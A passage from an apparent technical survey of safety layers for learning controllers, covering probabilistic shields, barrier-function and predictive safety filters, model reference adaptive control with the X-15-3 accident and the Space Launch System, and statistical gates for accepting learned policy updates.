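All these calculations need the probability of each outcome, which engineers rarely know exactly. They can estimate it from experience, but small samples are misleading. If an action causes no accidents in 10 tries, the simplest estimate of its risk is zero, but a standard 95 percent confidence interval extends to 31 percent. After 20,000 tries without an accident, the upper end falls below 0.02 percent.

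Hamel-De le Court and colleagues compute a shield that is safe for every set of probabilities within such intervals. They tested it on media streaming, a grid with bombs and a version of *Pac-Man*, using 10 to 20,000 samples of each action in each state. Shields based on the simplest estimates often missed the required level of safety with small or moderate samples. Shields based on intervals met it, but the agents earned less reward until there was more data. With too few samples, the intervals were sometimes so wide that no shield could meet the requirement. Each safety measurement used only 15 test episodes, so the proof is better evidence of safety than the measurements.

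Their method needs a simulator in which engineers can try every action in every state. Brorholt and colleagues collect the data while the agent learns. They assume that engineers know which outcomes are possible but not how likely they are. The program counts what happens after each action, turns the counts into intervals, and computes a new shield every 1,000 episodes. Suppose an action's risk is between 10 and 30 percent and the threshold is 20 percent. A cautious shield uses the upper figure and blocks the action, while an optimistic one uses the lower figure and allows it.

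A cautious shield can prevent the agent from ever discovering that an untested action is safe. To avoid this, Brorholt and colleagues deliberately accept some danger during training by having the agent take a random action on 5 percent of its steps, even if the shield would have blocked it.

One task rewarded an agent for reaching checkpoints near a gravity well without crashing into it:

| Agent | Reward | Unsafe episodes |
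|---|---|---|
| No shield | 30.35 | 99.2% |
| Shield using the true probabilities | 19.86 | 4.5% |
| Shield using learned probabilities | 8.27 | about 4% |

With learned probabilities, the agent earned less than half the reward it could earn with an accurate shield, at about the same level of safety. The learned shield's lookahead also made a large difference. With a lookahead of 6 steps, the agent earned a reward of 24.61, and 47.1 percent of episodes were unsafe. With 200 steps, the reward fell to 1.24, and 1.5 percent of episodes were unsafe. These shields apply a threshold at each step without accounting for past risk, so they don't guarantee a limit on total risk.

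Caution didn't always improve safety. In a task that required avoiding another aircraft, the agent found a mediocre route early on and followed it often, which narrowed the intervals along it. The cautious shield then treated that route as safer than the alternatives the agent had hardly tried, and kept the agent on it. Updating more often didn't reliably help either. With updates every 250 episodes instead of every 2,000, unsafe episodes fell from 8.2 percent to zero in the gravity task but rose from 7.0 to 12.9 percent in the aircraft task.

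Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding*, shield an agent without using a model to predict what happens next. The agent chooses among whole maneuvers, such as driving to the next intersection. Hand-written rules give the probability that each step is safe, and a neural network learns from experience how likely the agent is to complete the whole maneuver safely. On the larger of two simulated city maps, training the network alongside the agent reduced violations by 87 percent compared with an unshielded agent that chose among the same maneuvers, and by 83 percent compared with an agent trained under a safety constraint. Training the network beforehand brought violations close to zero, and the agent earned about as much reward as the others.

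This shield makes dangerous maneuvers less likely without forbidding them. It multiplies the agent's probability of choosing each maneuver by the estimated chance that the maneuver is safe, then rescales the results so they add up to 1. If an agent would otherwise be equally likely to choose a maneuver that is 99 percent safe and one that is 10 percent safe, it will still choose the dangerous one about 9 percent of the time. The experiments also assumed correct rules and perfect sensors, so violations could be more common on a real street.

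## Correcting an action as little as possible

Shields suit agents that choose from a short list of actions. But a throttle can take any value in a range, so a safety layer has many options between leaving the agent's command alone and braking as hard as possible. A safety filter usually picks the safe action closest to the proposed one. If any throttle up to 0.2 is safe, the filter reduces a proposed 0.6 to 0.2 and leaves a proposed 0.1 unchanged.

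"Closest" normally means the smallest squared difference. For a machine with several motors, the filter adds up the squared differences and finds the commands that minimize the total while meeting the safety conditions. If those conditions are linear in the commands, this is a *quadratic program*, which computers can solve quickly. Hobbs and colleagues note that these corrections come on gradually, which avoids the chattering of a switch but takes more computing.

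### Limiting how fast the margin shrinks

The filter needs a condition that separates safe actions from unsafe ones. Many filters use a *control barrier function*, a number h that is zero or more inside the safe set and negative outside it. For the car, h is the margin from earlier, 2d − v².

A filter could wait until h reaches zero and then act, but that would leave it no room for error. Instead, the condition applies everywhere in the safe set and becomes stricter as h shrinks:

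rate of change of h ≥ −αh.

The designer chooses a positive number α, which *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) describes as regulating how fast the barrier value h may decrease. When h is large, it may decrease quickly, but at h = 0 it may not decrease at all, so a car that starts in the safe set stays there. h is a control barrier function only if every state in the safe set has at least one available action that meets the condition.

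The car's distance falls at a rate of v, and its speed changes at a rate of a, the acceleration. The margin therefore changes at a rate of −2v(1 + a), and the condition becomes

a ≤ αh/(2v) − 1.

Full braking (a = −1) always satisfies this. At d = 8 and v = 3, h is 7. With α = 0.5, the limit is 3.5/6 − 1, or about −0.42, so the filter requires braking of at least about 0.42 even if the agent's action is to coast. With α = 2, the limit is 1.33, above full throttle, so the filter does not change any permitted action.

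The car could coast safely for another second from this state, so the lower setting over-intervenes. The same thing happens at other speeds. At d = 8, where the car can still stop from any speed up to 4, the filter steps in at these speeds:

| α | Filter limits full throttle above | Filter requires braking above |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.66 | 2.47 |
| 1 | 2.47 | 3.12 |
| 2 | 3.12 | 3.53 |
| 10 | 3.80 | 3.90 |

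A low α also has advantages. In *Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions*, Wabersich, Berkel and colleagues (2025) recommend early, smooth intervention for machines with slow actuators or noisy sensors.

At α = 2, the condition allows full throttle for only 0.07 seconds before the margin is small enough for the filter to start reducing the throttle. A computer that checked once a second and held full throttle in between would take the car out of the safe set. Filters that run at fixed intervals therefore use a different condition, which requires h at the next check to be at least (1 − s) times its current value, with s between 0 and 1. With one check a second, s = 1 allows the car a throttle of up to 0.14, and s = 0.5 requires braking of at least 0.38. As s approaches 0, the filter requires almost full braking.

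### Finding a barrier that works

The obvious h often gives the filter no basis for choosing an action. If h were just the distance d, its rate of change would be −v, which doesn't depend on the acceleration, so the condition would be true or false whatever the agent did.

Wabersich, Berkel and colleagues at Bosch build the barrier from a safe set that engineers have already computed. The barrier value h is 1 minus the state's distance from the center of the set, measured as a fraction of the distance to the edge in that direction. A state 80 percent of the way out has h = 0.2. With s = 0.25, h must be at least 0.15 at the next check, so the state can be at most 85 percent of the way out. The method needs a linear system and a safe set with no dents or holes. On an electric motor that needed a new command every 150 microseconds, the filter took at most 28 microseconds.

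There may also be no action that meets the filter's condition. Suppose a designer believes the car's brakes are twice as strong as they are, and uses h = 4d − v². At d = 8 and v = 5, h is 7, which looks safe. But with α = 0.5, the condition requires braking of at least 1.65, and the car can brake at no more than 1. Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems*, work out in advance where such conflicts between safety and actuator limits can arise, and which ones would remain under any choice of setting.

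These conflicts can cause safety failures. *Predicted-Flow Control Barrier Functions for Real-Time Safe Optimal Control* (2026) reports that in 100 simulated trials with a ground robot, a comparison controller committed eight safety violations because its barrier filter had no solution. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, lists a fallback for failed optimization and up-to-date state estimates among a filter's requirements.

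### Searching for a whole safe plan

In *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems*, Wabersich and Zeilinger (2018) designed a *predictive safety filter* for learning agents. At each step, the filter searches for a plan, a sequence of actions that obeys every safety rule and ends in a backup set, so it doesn't need a formula for the whole safe set. From all such plans, it picks one whose first action is as close as possible to the one the agent proposed, and carries out only that action. If it later finds no new plan, it follows the rest of the last one, as Black-Box Simplex does.

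Unlike Black-Box Simplex, a predictive filter can adjust the agent's command instead of only accepting or rejecting it. Suppose the car is at d = 8 and v = 3, the agent proposes full throttle, each action lasts one second, and every plan must end with the car at rest. The result depends on how long a plan the filter can consider:

| Length of plan | Closest safe first action |
|---|---|
| 3 seconds | Full braking |
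| 4 seconds | Coasting |
| 5 seconds | Throttle of 0.125 |

A longer plan makes the filter less conservative, until the brakes become the limit. Plans longer than five seconds don't help here, because the car already uses all the available room.

A barrier filter solves for one command, while a predictive filter solves for every command in the plan, which takes more computing. *Predictive control barrier functions for piecewise affine systems with non-smooth constraints* (2025) reports a predictive filter that is less conservative than standard barrier filters. It also replaces the search for commands with an approximate formula that uses only basic arithmetic and comparisons. In a simulation of heating a building, the formula reduced computing time by up to a factor of 100, with little change in how close the temperature stayed to its target.

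How reliable the plan is depends on how accurate the model is. Wabersich and Zeilinger's 2018 design can use a model learned from data. It leaves extra room around the planned path, and this room grows with each step because prediction errors build up. Safety then holds with a chosen probability instead of certainty. Wabersich and Zeilinger (2021) warn in *Predictive control barrier functions* that even minor deviations from the model can make the filter fail. For example, a gust might push a drone slightly too close to a wall, where no plan obeys every rule. They add a second search that penalizes violations instead of forbidding them, so it always has an answer. This search guides the system back to where the original filter works.

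### Why the smallest correction can be short-sighted

Making the smallest correction at every step doesn't necessarily minimize the total. Suppose an agent always coasts, and the car is at d = 8 and v = 3. A filter with a very high α does nothing until d = 4.5 and then brakes fully for three seconds. Braking at 0.56 from the start would also stop the car before the wall. If we measure a correction by its square multiplied by how long it lasts, the total is 3 for waiting and 1.7 for braking early.

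A lower α would also spread out the braking, but even when the agent was about to brake anyway. *Non-Myopic Safety Filtering with Learned Intervention Cost-to-Go* (Autenrieb, Spiller and colleagues, 2026) takes the agent's later behavior into account. It trains a neural network to estimate the total cost of the corrections still to come from each state. For each possible command, the filter adds the cost of correcting now to the change in that estimate, and penalizes the command if the sum is too high. Every command must still meet the barrier condition, so a bad estimate can lead to unnecessary correction but can't make the filter accept a command that breaks the condition.

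The filter was tested on a simulated drone that had to fly around two spherical obstacles. In one run, the agent's first command met the barrier condition, so an ordinary filter left it unchanged. But the network estimated that the unchanged command would add 2.04 to the cost of later corrections. The new filter made a correction with a cost of 0.72, which reduced the estimated future cost by 0.70. Over the whole run, the cost fell from 218 to 94, and the drone's smallest clearance rose from 6 to 22 centimeters.

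These are the averages over 100 starting points that the researchers had not used for training or tuning:

| Filter | Total cost of corrections | Computing time per step |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary barrier filter | 200.5 | 0.31 ms |
| Barrier filter with learned future cost | 101.3 | 3.31 ms |
| Predictive filter, 15 steps ahead | 83.8 | 24.97 ms |

The learned filter corrected the agent's actions less than the ordinary filter did from every starting point, and about half as much on average. Two more networks, trained from different random starting weights, reduced the correction by nearly the same amount. The predictive filter corrected even less but took more than seven times as long, because it had to choose 45 numbers at each step instead of three.

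The safety guarantee requires an exact model and a barrier condition that some action can always satisfy. Savings are not guaranteed in general, although engineers can often confirm them after a run. The network learned to estimate the future cost for one fixed controller, with the obstacles always in the same places. If the agent learns to fly differently, the barrier still applies, but the estimates may be out of date and the savings may disappear.

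#### When the closest safe action is to stop

Suppose a robot heads straight for a goal directly behind a pillar. Near the pillar, the safe action closest to "forward" may be to stop. The agent keeps proposing to go forward, so the robot stays there. *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (2025) studies such unwanted resting points, along with filtered systems that circle endlessly or drift away without limit.

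Predictive filters can get stuck too. In *Predictive Safety Filter for Multi-Modal Learned Policies*, Jun and Joa (2026) simulated a car that could park in any of four places and had a learned plan for each. A wall blocked the places that the agent preferred at first. With a filter that stayed close to the preferred plan, the car never crashed, but it stopped near the wall and didn't park in any of 50 runs. Jun and Joa's filter treats all four plans as acceptable to different degrees and looks for the safe path that best fits the whole set. With this filter, the car parked in 48 of 50 runs when the filter looked one second ahead and in all 50 when it looked two seconds ahead, and it never crashed.

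With the wall removed and a one-second lookahead, the simpler filter still parked in none of 50 runs, while the new one parked in all 50. With a two-second lookahead, the simpler filter parked in all 50 and the new one in 49. So the simpler filter did as well only when the wall was gone and it looked two seconds ahead. Considering all the plans together took about 80 milliseconds per step, compared with 237 for correcting each plan separately when the wall was there. But the new filter doesn't guarantee that a safe plan will still exist at the next step, because its plans need not end in a known safe set. Jun and Joa leave that guarantee and moving obstacles to future work.

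### Blending the agent's action with the fallback

Instead of searching for the closest safe action, a layer can mix the agent's action with the fallback's. Cao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition*, use the formula

action = (1 − λ) × agent's action + λ × fallback's action.

The weight λ rises from 0 in clearly safe states to 1 at the edge of the safe set, where the fallback takes over completely. If m is the remaining margin on a scale from 1 to 0,

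λ = (e^(p(1 − m)) − 1)/(e^p − 1).

A larger p delays the intervention. With half the margin left, the fallback's share is 38 percent at p = 1 and 8 percent at p = 5. The agent learns p along with its task. In one simulation, an agent had to balance a pole on a cart away from the fallback's target position. It learned a larger p when the two positions were farther apart.

Blending also reduces the random variation that the agent uses to explore, so it experiments less near danger. Cao and colleagues compared their method, AutoSafe, with a Simplex switch in four simulated tasks, averaging over five training runs:

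| Task | Simplex: reward | Simplex: violations | AutoSafe: reward | AutoSafe: violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole | 384.5 | 0 | 477.7 | 0 |
| Controlling blood glucose | −124.0 | 0 | −131.2 | 0 |
| Flying a drone to a goal | 17.5 | 50 | 740.8 | 0 |
| Walking on uneven ground | 1,880.5 | 0.2 | 2,015.2 | 0 |

The largest gain was on the drone, where the agent with the Simplex switch hardly learned the task. Violations occurred in all four tasks with a barrier filter. AutoSafe also trained safely on a real cart and pole, where a small onboard computer issued 50 commands a second.

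The average of two reasonable actions can be a bad one. If the agent steers left around a pillar and the fallback steers right, blending them equally sends the agent straight at it. AutoSafe then has to rely on the fallback taking full control at the edge of the safe set, so the fallback and the margin must both be correct. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that an inaccurate model can hurt performance and that moving obstacles may require changes to the design.

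### Learning the filter itself

*Verifiable Model-Free Safety Filters via Reinforcement Learning* (Yin, Lu and colleagues, 2026) trains the filter by trial and error instead of deriving it from a model. The filter still solves a quadratic program, but it learns the numbers that define the constraints. Training penalizes it for breaking safety rules and for changing the proposed command, and rewards it for leaving the command almost untouched.

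In simulations of a simple moving object, a set of water tanks and a pole on a cart, the filter received commands from a standard controller with random noise added. It had no violations at any noise level. On the cart, it needed about 60,000 arithmetic operations per step, compared with 2.2 million for a predictive filter.

At low noise, the learned filter changed commands more than the predictive one, though both changed them very little. At high noise, the predictive filter sometimes found no solution. Yin and colleagues blame its limited lookahead, which they say let the system drift into states it couldn't recover from. But bad commands alone shouldn't leave a predictive filter without a solution if it has an exact model and a suitable final safe set, so the failures may reflect how they built this one. On the cart, it also used a simplified model.

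Yin and colleagues provide a test that can prove a trained filter safe for every proposed command. The test applies only to linear systems and requires their equations, so engineers need a model to certify the filter even though they can train it without one. The test also assumes that the filter solves its quadratic program exactly, but in use the filter stops after a fixed number of rounds, such as ten, to save computation, and its answer may still be approximate.

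## Holding an adaptive controller to a reference model

Shields and filters correct an agent's actions and leave its learning alone. In *model reference adaptive control*, engineers restrict the learning. They write a *reference model*, which describes how the machine should respond to commands, and the controller adjusts itself until the machine responds that way. It usually does this by changing a few *gains*, numbers that set how strongly it reacts to each measurement.

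The method came out of aircraft design in the 1950s. An aircraft responds very differently to its controls at different speeds and altitudes, so a single set of gains rarely suits a whole flight.

### How the gain adjusts itself

Suppose a car is cruising on an open road, and x is how much faster than its cruising speed it is going, in meters per second. With a dot for "rate of change", its motion is

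ẋ = ax + u,

where u is the acceleration from the throttle or brakes. The number a describes drag. It changes with the wind and the load, and the controller doesn't know it.

The reference model describes an ideal car:

ẋₘ = −0.5xₘ + r,

where r is the driver's command. If r is 1, the ideal car speeds up smoothly by 2 meters per second. The controller uses u = θx + r, where θ is its gain, so the real car follows ẋ = (a + θ)x + r. The two cars respond identically if a + θ = −0.5. If a is −0.1, for example, the ideal gain θ* is −0.4.

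The controller can't calculate θ* without knowing a. It can measure the *tracking error* e = x − xₘ, however, and it changes the gain at a rate proportional to the error times the state:

θ̇ = −γxe.

The designer chooses the learning rate γ, a positive number. If x is 3 and xₘ is 2, the car is going too fast and e is 1. With γ = 0.01, the gain falls by 0.03 per second, so the controller holds the car back more firmly.

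To show that this works, let φ = θ − θ* be the error in the gain. Subtracting the ideal car's equation from the real one's gives ė = −0.5e + φx. Now consider the quantity

V = e² + φ²/γ.

Its rate of change is 2e(−0.5e + φx) + 2φθ̇/γ. Substituting the update rule turns the last term into −2φxe, which cancels the 2φxe in the first, and leaves

V̇ = −e².

V can therefore never grow, so both errors stay bounded. V also keeps falling as long as the car differs from the model, and it can't fall below zero, so for any bounded command the tracking error must approach zero. A quantity like V is called a *Lyapunov function*. In *A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning*, Annaswamy and Fradkov (2021) recount that a rule from 1958 moved the gain in whichever direction reduced the squared error. That rule could make a system unstable, and researchers replaced it with rules built around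 Lyapunov functions.

The proof doesn't show that the gain reaches its correct value. If the driver asks for no change and the car settles at its cruising speed, x and e are both zero and the gain stops changing. To find the right gain, the controller needs commands that vary enough to reveal it, a condition known as *persistent excitation*. Annaswamy and Fradkov stress that good tracking doesn't require this condition, so the controller can behave well before it has learned the machine's true properties.

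### What the proof needs and what it leaves out

The proof assumes that an ideal gain exists. For the car one always does. For a machine with several state variables and one input, the *matching condition* requires gains θ* and k* for which

A + bθ*ᵀ = Aₘ and bk* = bₘ.

Here A and b describe how the machine's state changes by itself and in response to the input, and Aₘ and bₘ describe the same for the reference model. A designer can easily write down a reference model that no gain can match. For example, a car's distance to a wall shrinks at exactly the car's speed whatever the throttle setting, so no gain can match a model in which the distance shrinks at twice the speed. The designer also has to know the sign of k*, in other words which way the machine moves when the input increases. With the wrong sign, each update makes the gain worse.

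This is a tracking method, not an override, because it never blocks a command or switches to a fallback. The reference model doesn't represent walls, so if the driver's command leads into one, even a perfectly adapted car will hit it. The tracking error can also be large before it dies out. If the car starts with no tracking error but a gain that is off by 0.2, V starts at 0.04/0.01 = 4, so the proof guarantees only that the error won't exceed 2 meters per second.

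Adaptive control can still help a safety layer, because an adaptive fallback might cope with the physical faults that Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha warned can defeat a fixed fallback. Adaptive control itself becomes a form of oversight when engineers limit what the controller may learn.

### How adaptation goes wrong

Suppose the driver asks for no change, so xₘ is 0, but the speed sensor randomly reads 0.2 too high or too low. Then x and e are both 0.2 when the reading is high and −0.2 when it is low. Their product is 0.04 either way, so the errors don't cancel out and the gain keeps falling, which is called *parameter drift*. With γ = 0.01, the gain falls by 0.0004 per second, or 1.44 per hour, although the ideal gain is only −0.4.

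In the car's equation, a more negative gain only makes the car steadier. But real machines have delays that such equations leave out, and reacting too strongly to old information makes a machine swing back and forth.

In the 1980s, Rohrs and colleagues published a counterexample that made this problem famous. Hussain, Matsutani and colleagues (2013), in *Adaptive Control of Scalar Plants in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*, reproduce it with these numbers:

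| Part | Equation or value |
|---|---|
| Machine, as the designer models it | ẋ = −x + 2u |
| Reference model | ẋₘ = −3xₘ + 3r |
| Ideal gain | −1 |
| Lag the designer left out | Second-order, natural frequency 15.13 radians per second, damping 0.99 |
| Command | r = 0.3 + 1.85 sin(16.1t) |
| Gain beyond which the real loop is unstable | about −17 |

The system can become unstable even though the machine is stable by itself and the missing lag is fast and well damped. At 16.1 radians per second, the delays add up to half a cycle, so the machine moves down when the command pushes up. On average, the update rule responds by making the gain more negative. The constant part of the command, 0.3, pulls the gain back toward −1. With these numbers, that pull is slightly too weak at every gain, so the gain drifts slowly toward instability. In Hussain and colleagues' simulation, it took 1,377 seconds,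 about 23 minutes, to reach the edge of the range they allowed. When they removed the limit, the system became unstable.

Slow drift in a controller's gains is hard to detect from its performance. Annaswamy and Fradkov describe *bursting*, in which the gains drift while tracking still looks good, until the system briefly becomes unstable and the error shoots up. The violent motion gives the controller enough information to find better gains and settle down, after which the drift can begin again. A monitor that checked only the tracking error would probably raise the alarm too late, so it would be better to monitor the gains.

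### The X-15-3 accident

On November 15, 1967, the rocket plane X-15-3 broke up in flight, killing its pilot, Michael Adams. *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* calls this the first and only fatal aerospace accident involving an adaptive flight control system.

NASA and the Air Force flew three X-15s, and only this one had the adaptive controller, Honeywell's MH-96. *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*, by Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky, explains that the MH-96 compared the aircraft's rotation with a simple model of the desired response. It raised its gains as far as it could and lowered them when oscillations at around half a cycle per second grew too large, rather than using a Lyapunov rule to set them. Pilots generally rated this aircraft as good as the other two or better, especially during reentry.

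The accident began with an electrical fault, not with the controller. NASA's *50 Years Later, the X-15 Is Still a Platform for Knowledge* traces the fault to the motor of an experiment in a wing pod. The motor contained a high-voltage part that nobody on the project knew about. The part had caused no trouble on lower flights, but in the thin air at high altitude it arced and disturbed the aircraft's critical electronics.

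The nose drifted to one side and was 15 degrees off by the time the aircraft reached its peak altitude of 266,000 feet. The pilot, Adams, had poor information. Engineers had modified an important flight instrument for a scientific task, and it didn't show which mode it was in. Other failing systems gave him conflicting readings. Ground controllers could see faults but didn't tell him about them, because they assumed he understood the situation better than they did. Popular Science's *In a Fight Between a Pilot and his Aircraft* adds that he may have had vertigo and played it down. The aircraft went into a spin at five times the speed of sound.

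The adaptive controller did its clearest damage after Adams got out of the spin at 118,000 feet, upside down and diving at Mach 4.7. The MH-96 then went into a *limit cycle*, a self-sustaining oscillation that prevented him from pulling out of the dive. The aircraft broke up at about 65,000 feet.

Dydek and colleagues give the controller a larger role in the accident. They simulated the aircraft with the MH-96 and assumed that the electrical fault had reduced the effectiveness of one tail surface by 80 percent. The simulated aircraft drifted off its heading, dived and oscillated much as the real one had. When they simulated the same failure with a modern adaptive controller that has a stability proof, the aircraft completed the flight. They conclude that the modern controller would have flown all of the program's roughly 200 flights safely.

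That conclusion goes too far. The simulation assumed an 80 percent loss to represent a fault nobody measured, and it did not include the pilot's confusion. The modern controller also had more measurements and a better fixed controller underneath, so its adaptation rule may have contributed little to its success. The simulation is evidence that the MH-96 could turn a partial failure into a loss of control, but it is weaker evidence that this happened on that flight.

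NASA's analysts found the limit cycle with a classical approximation that engineers could have used in the 1960s, and they doubt that simulation alone would have revealed it. Such oscillations had seemed harmless when people considered the flight controls by themselves, but they became deadly in combination with the other failures.

### Three ways to restrain an update

A *dead zone* stops the learning when the error is small:

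θ̇ = −γxe if |e| > ε, and θ̇ = 0 otherwise.

With ε = 0.3, the jittery sensor no longer moves the car's gain. A dead zone also protects against outside forces if it is wide enough. If gusts push the car with an acceleration of up to 0.1, then V̇ is at most −e² + 0.2|e|, which is negative whenever |e| exceeds 0.2, so ε should be at least 0.2. However, the controller never corrects an error smaller than ε, so the car could travel 0.3 meters per second too fast indefinitely. If the designer underestimates the noise or the gusts, the drift returns.

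*Projection* keeps the gain in a fixed range. Hussain and colleagues use an outer limit θ_max and a slightly smaller inner limit θ′. Between the two, they multiply any update that would push the gain farther out by

(θ_max² − θ²)/(θ_max² − θ′²).

This factor falls from 1 at the inner limit to 0 at the outer one, so the gain changes more slowly as it nears the outer limit and stops there. Updates that move the gain back inward apply in full. The gain stays in range however the machine behaves, which makes this the easiest of the three guarantees to check.

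How well projection works depends on where the limits are. If they are too tight, the ideal gain may lie outside them. Suppose the car's gain must stay between −0.5 and 0.5, and deep snow makes a equal to −1.2. The ideal gain is then 0.7, but the controller can only reach 0.5, so a command of r = 1 raises the speed by 1.43 instead of 2. If the limits are too loose, the system may be stable but perform very badly. Hussain and colleagues set the limit at 16.7 in Rohrs's example, just short of the point of instability. With the gain held there, the machine would swing by about 8 in each direction, while the reference model swings by about 0.34. A limit of 3 would have kept the machine's swing to about 0.2.

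*Leakage* constantly pulls the gain back toward a fixed value θ₀ that engineers have already checked:

θ̇ = −γxe − σ(θ − θ₀).

It has the same effect as penalizing distance from θ₀. Annaswamy and Fradkov compare it to regularization in machine learning, where a similar penalty discourages large weights. With σ = 0.01, the jittery sensor can push the car's gain at most 0.04 from θ₀.

The pull continues even when the learned gain is right, so some tracking error remains. Suppose engineers chose θ₀ = −0.2 for a car with more drag, the ideal gain is now −0.4, and the driver's command is r = 1. With γ = 0.01, the car settles as follows:

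| Leakage σ | Final gain | Speed error (m/s) |
|---|---|---|
| No learning at all | −0.20 | 1.33 |
| 0.1 | −0.31 | 0.45 |
| 0.01 | −0.38 | 0.09 |
| 0 | −0.40 | 0 |

Leakage also returns the gain to near θ₀ over a long stretch of steady driving, so the controller has to learn it again at the next command.

Engineers can combine the rules. Dydek and colleagues' modern X-15 controller has a leakage term that switches on only when the gains exceed a limit, so it adds no error in ordinary flight. In newer designs, engineers also try to reduce the error the rules leave. Vernade, Eberhard and colleagues (2026), in *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Control*, point to a design based on a dead zone that can make this error as small as the designer likes, even when the machine's properties are very uncertain.

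### NASA's Space Launch System

On NASA's Space Launch System, the rocket for the Artemis moon missions, a conventional controller steers using gains planned before launch. An adaptive part only multiplies that controller's steering commands by a number k. When k is 1, the rocket flies exactly as it would without adaptation.

VanZwieten, Wall and colleagues (2023), in *Path to First Flight of Adaptive Augmenting Control*, list three objectives. The controller should adapt as little as possible when the conventional one is doing well, respond more strongly when the rocket strays far from its expected motion, and respond less strongly when fast oscillations appear in the commands. Leaving aside its limits and some filtering, the rule is

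k̇/c = Kₑyₑ − Kₛyₛ − (k − 1).

The signal yₑ grows with the error relative to a reference model, and yₛ grows with high-frequency activity in the steering commands. Kₑ and Kₛ weight these signals, and c sets the speed of adaptation. If the first term is 0.3 and the second is 0.1, k settles at 1.2. When both terms fade, the last term, leakage, returns k to 1. Fixed limits serve the same purpose as projection. In an early version they were 0.5 and 2, so the adaptive part could at most halve or double the response.

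The middle term is there because a rocket bends and its fuel sloshes. In 1995 a Conestoga rocket was lost after engineers misjudged the frequency at which it would bend. Its controller kept reacting to the bending until the steering system ran out of hydraulic fluid. The middle term would also counteract the kind of drift in Rohrs's example, since it lowers the gain when the commands oscillate quickly. NASA says the design borrows from the X-15's MH-96 controller, but the MH-96 raised its gains until it detected trouble, while the new controller returns by default to a gain that engineers have already analyzed.

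#### Tests on a fighter jet

In 2013 NASA tested the software in about 100 simulated ascents on an F/A-18 fighter programmed to respond like the much slower rocket. The most demanding tests used a real vibration in the jet's body. In *In-Flight Suppression of a Destabilized F/A-18 Structural Mode*, Wall, VanZwieten and colleagues measured this flexing at about 9.5 cycles per second, then amplified it through the controls until it was unstable.

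Without adaptation, the vibration grew until the tail surfaces were moving as fast as they could, and the pilot could feel it. Adaptation lowered k and kept the vibration much smaller. In a harsher version of the test, k repeatedly hit its lower limit of 0.5. Adaptation still reduced the vibration, but it couldn't lower k any further.

A test can show how a controller handles an instability only if the instability occurs, and Wall and colleagues had trouble reproducing theirs from one flight to the next. On a later flight, the same settings produced a weaker vibration, probably because the jet was carrying less fuel.

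#### The first launch

NASA spent two more years, from 2014 to 2016, analyzing the controller's stability. A Lyapunov proof covers a modified version of the rule that omits the term for fast oscillations. No known proof technique covers that term, so engineers relied on approximations and on simulations designed to make the controller fail. In simulation, the adaptive part let the overall gain be off by an average of 5 more decibels, a factor of about 1.8, before the rocket became unstable.

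The rocket first flew on November 16, 2022, on the uncrewed Artemis I mission. For most of the ascent, k stayed within 10 percent of 1. It moved farther from 1 in one axis between 110 and 130 seconds into the flight, as the two boosters burned out unevenly, but stayed well within the range engineers had predicted. It also varied more than expected in roll, which the engineers later attributed to friction in the engine mounts.

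This is good evidence for the first objective but provides little information about the other two, because nothing went wrong that would have required a large correction. The evidence for those still comes from the F/A-18 flights and the simulations.

### Adaptive control under a learned policy

Vernade and colleagues combine the two kinds of learning. Their example is the Half-Cheetah, a simulated running robot with six joints. They trained a neural network to make it run, using a standard reinforcement learning algorithm for about 200,000 steps. They then stopped the training and halved the friction in every joint partway through a long run. The robot's performance dropped sharply because the network was still applying forces suited to the original friction.

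In the combined design, the network sets target joint angles, and a low-level controller moves the joints to those angles. This alone helped only slightly. Vernade and colleagues then recorded 200,000 steps of normal running, fitted a simple reference model to how the joints had responded, and used an adaptive controller to restore that response after the friction changed. The robot ran well again without the network being retrained.

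The researchers had to depart from the theory to make the method work on a running robot. No linear reference model can reproduce the impact of the robot's feet hitting the ground, so the tracking error became too large to be useful. They reset the model to the robot's actual state at every step, which gives up the stability guarantee. They also used a tiny learning rate and limited the gain to between −0.3 and 0.3.

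The test was favorable because the designers knew that only friction would change, and they let only the gain that compensates for friction adapt. A broken joint or a heavy load might require adaptation that they had disabled. Continuing to train the network is another option, and Vernade and colleagues don't claim that their method is better.

The combined design compensates for changes in the robot's body, but not for mistakes in the learned policy. If the network outputs joint angles that make the robot fall, a well-adapted controller will track them accurately.

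## Accepting or rejecting a learned update

Engineers can keep out bad policies with an update gate, which accepts or rejects each newly learned policy (the *candidate*) before the agent uses it. This check can usually take far longer than a shield's or a filter's, but one mistake can affect every action until someone notices it.

### Testing a candidate

A basic gate has five steps:

1. Freeze the current policy and the candidate, so that neither changes during the test.
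2. Gather episodes (complete runs of the task) that played no part in training the candidate.
3. Estimate the candidate's average return, meaning its total reward per episode, and how often it causes harm.
4. Deploy the candidate only if a lower confidence bound on its return is above the current policy's return, and an upper confidence bound on its rate of harm is below a set limit.
5. Keep the old policy ready to restore.

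Suppose the current policy's return is 100, the candidate's estimated return is 104, and returns have a standard deviation of 50. With n episodes, the one-sided 95 percent lower bound on the candidate's expected return is 104 − 1.645 × 50/√n.

| Episodes | Standard error | Lower bound | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 2.50 | 99.9 | Reject |
| 900 | 1.67 | 101.3 | Accept |

A rejected candidate isn't necessarily worse. If its true return is 104, a test with 400 episodes rejects it about half the time, and a test with 900 still rejects it more than a fifth of the time.

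The example also treats the current policy's return as known exactly. If engineers estimate it from another 900 episodes, the lower bound on the improvement is only 0.1. Running both policies in the same situations makes the estimate of the improvement more precise, because differences between easy and hard episodes then largely cancel out.

An update gate should test for harm separately from average performance, because a good average can hide rare accidents. If a candidate update has no accidents in 900 episodes, the 95 percent upper bound on its accident rate is still about 1 in 300. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 episodes without an accident. An update gate is therefore a poor substitute for a layer that checks individual actions.

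### Using episodes from an older policy

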